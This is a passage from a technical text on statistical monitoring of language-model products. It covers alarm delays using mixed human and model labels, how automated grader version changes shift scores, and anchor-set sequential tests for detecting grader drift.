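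The alarm rule and its limit on false alarms are the same as for the risk tests with full labels. Zhang and colleagues estimate η from the previous 60 time steps, so it meets the condition that η depend only on earlier data.

In the experiments, each time step had one true label and 15 labels made by a model. The total false-alarm probability was usually 25%, which is high for practical use. The table gives the approximate time of each alarm.

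| Task | Error passes the tolerance | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with both kinds of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification with growing noise | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Question answering by a language model | 280 | 530 | 500 |

The combined labels shortened the delay by about 20% on the images and 12% on the questions. An unsupervised monitor never raised an alarm on the images during the experiment. On the question task, a better labeling model led to earlier alarms, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small Qwen model. With η fixed at 1, the small model's alarm came at step 528, barely earlier than with true labels alone.

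The method doesn't solve the problem of late labels. If human labels arrive 37 days late, the operator can compare them with the grader's labels only for outputs at least 37 days old. Using that comparison to correct today's estimate assumes that the grader's bias hasn't changed since then.

### When the grader changes

Many operators of language models rely on automated graders without regular human labels, so a change in the grader can look like a change in the product. In the running example, the error rises by 2 points in the first 100 days. A grader update that lowered the measured error by 2 points would hide that entire rise.

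In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured such changes by having 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes shifted the average score, by between 19 and 133 points. The largest shift came from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, which lowered the average by 133 points, so a group of students would have appeared to decline even though their essays were the same. Correlation with human scores was a poor indicator of how harshly a model graded. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every model, although the average scores from the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points.

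A newer grader isn't always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive model versions score the same research proposals and found three kinds of change:

- The scale shifts, but the order of the proposals stays roughly the same. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Recalibrating the scores can correct the average.
- The order changes. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher. No conversion of the old scores can reproduce the new order, so the operator has to rescore the old items or keep the old grader.
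- The grader stops distinguishing good work from bad. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it still wrote a different explanation for each. Zhang and Yang recommend not using such a grader.

A grader that gives nearly everything the same score is especially dangerous for monitoring, because its average can stay flat while quality falls. Zhang and Yang also report that 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed with the Mistral update. Much of that change was random, since turnover was only 14 percentage points higher than between repeated runs of the same version.

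One proposal is to check a new grader on a small set of reference items, using about 200 calls, before it scores anything important. The limits for this check were chosen after much of the data had been seen, but were then tested unchanged on two other pairs of models. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the check correctly identified the new grader as usable but stricter, but it understated the difference, at 0.45 standard deviations compared with 0.73 on the larger set of proposals.

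### Checks against a fixed human-graded set

A planned update gives the operator time for such a check, but suppliers can change or retire a model without notice, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns. The operator can detect such changes by regularly regrading an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with human scores. Changes in the product can't affect these outputs, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the grader.

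Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turns this into a sequential test. For each regraded anchor, g is the gap between the grader's score and the human one, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and q₀ is its average at the start. To detect a harsher grader, the test begins with a value of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

1 + λ(q₀ − g),

where λ depends only on earlier results. If the grader hasn't changed, the expected multiplier is 1, and the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A second product with the opposite sign detects a more lenient grader, and the alarm limit rises to allow for running several tests at once.

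Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 outputs in which the grader changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five outputs, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. A common alternative, an ordinary test repeated on a rolling window, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in the first dataset.

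A harsher grader can set off the product's alarm before the anchors show that the grader has changed, so Li waits for a set number of outputs before attributing the alarm to the product. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, waiting for 50 outputs led to the wrong conclusion in 29 of 120 runs, and waiting for 300 led to it in 10.

Smaller changes take more anchors to detect. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading 20 essays would have detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. For right-or-wrong grades like those in the running example, the earlier formula for probe sets applies. If 5% of the grades flip, an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point change requires about 3,100 anchors. Most of the extra cost is for automated regrading, since the human scores can be reused.

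The operator can also use human scores to correct the grader. With 100 human-scored essays for each version, Sunkavalli reduced the false 133-point decline to almost zero on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Grades for individual essays remained inaccurate, as the typical error across all 12 graders fell only from 191 points to about 160.

An anchor set can't reveal a blind spot the grader has always had, such as an outdated fact it shares with the model, because the grader's scores on the old anchors stay the same. Adding more automated graders may not help either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that they can agree with one another while diverging from human judgment.

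Pooling outputs across topics can also hide a decline that a cheap grader misses. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell on only one topic, and the cheap grader still gave the worse outputs high scores. A monitor that combined all topics never detected the decline, even with a stronger grader checking up to 30% of the outputs. Monitoring each topic separately did detect it. If the stronger grader had also scored the worse outputs too highly, finding the decline would have required new human labels on recent outputs from that topic.
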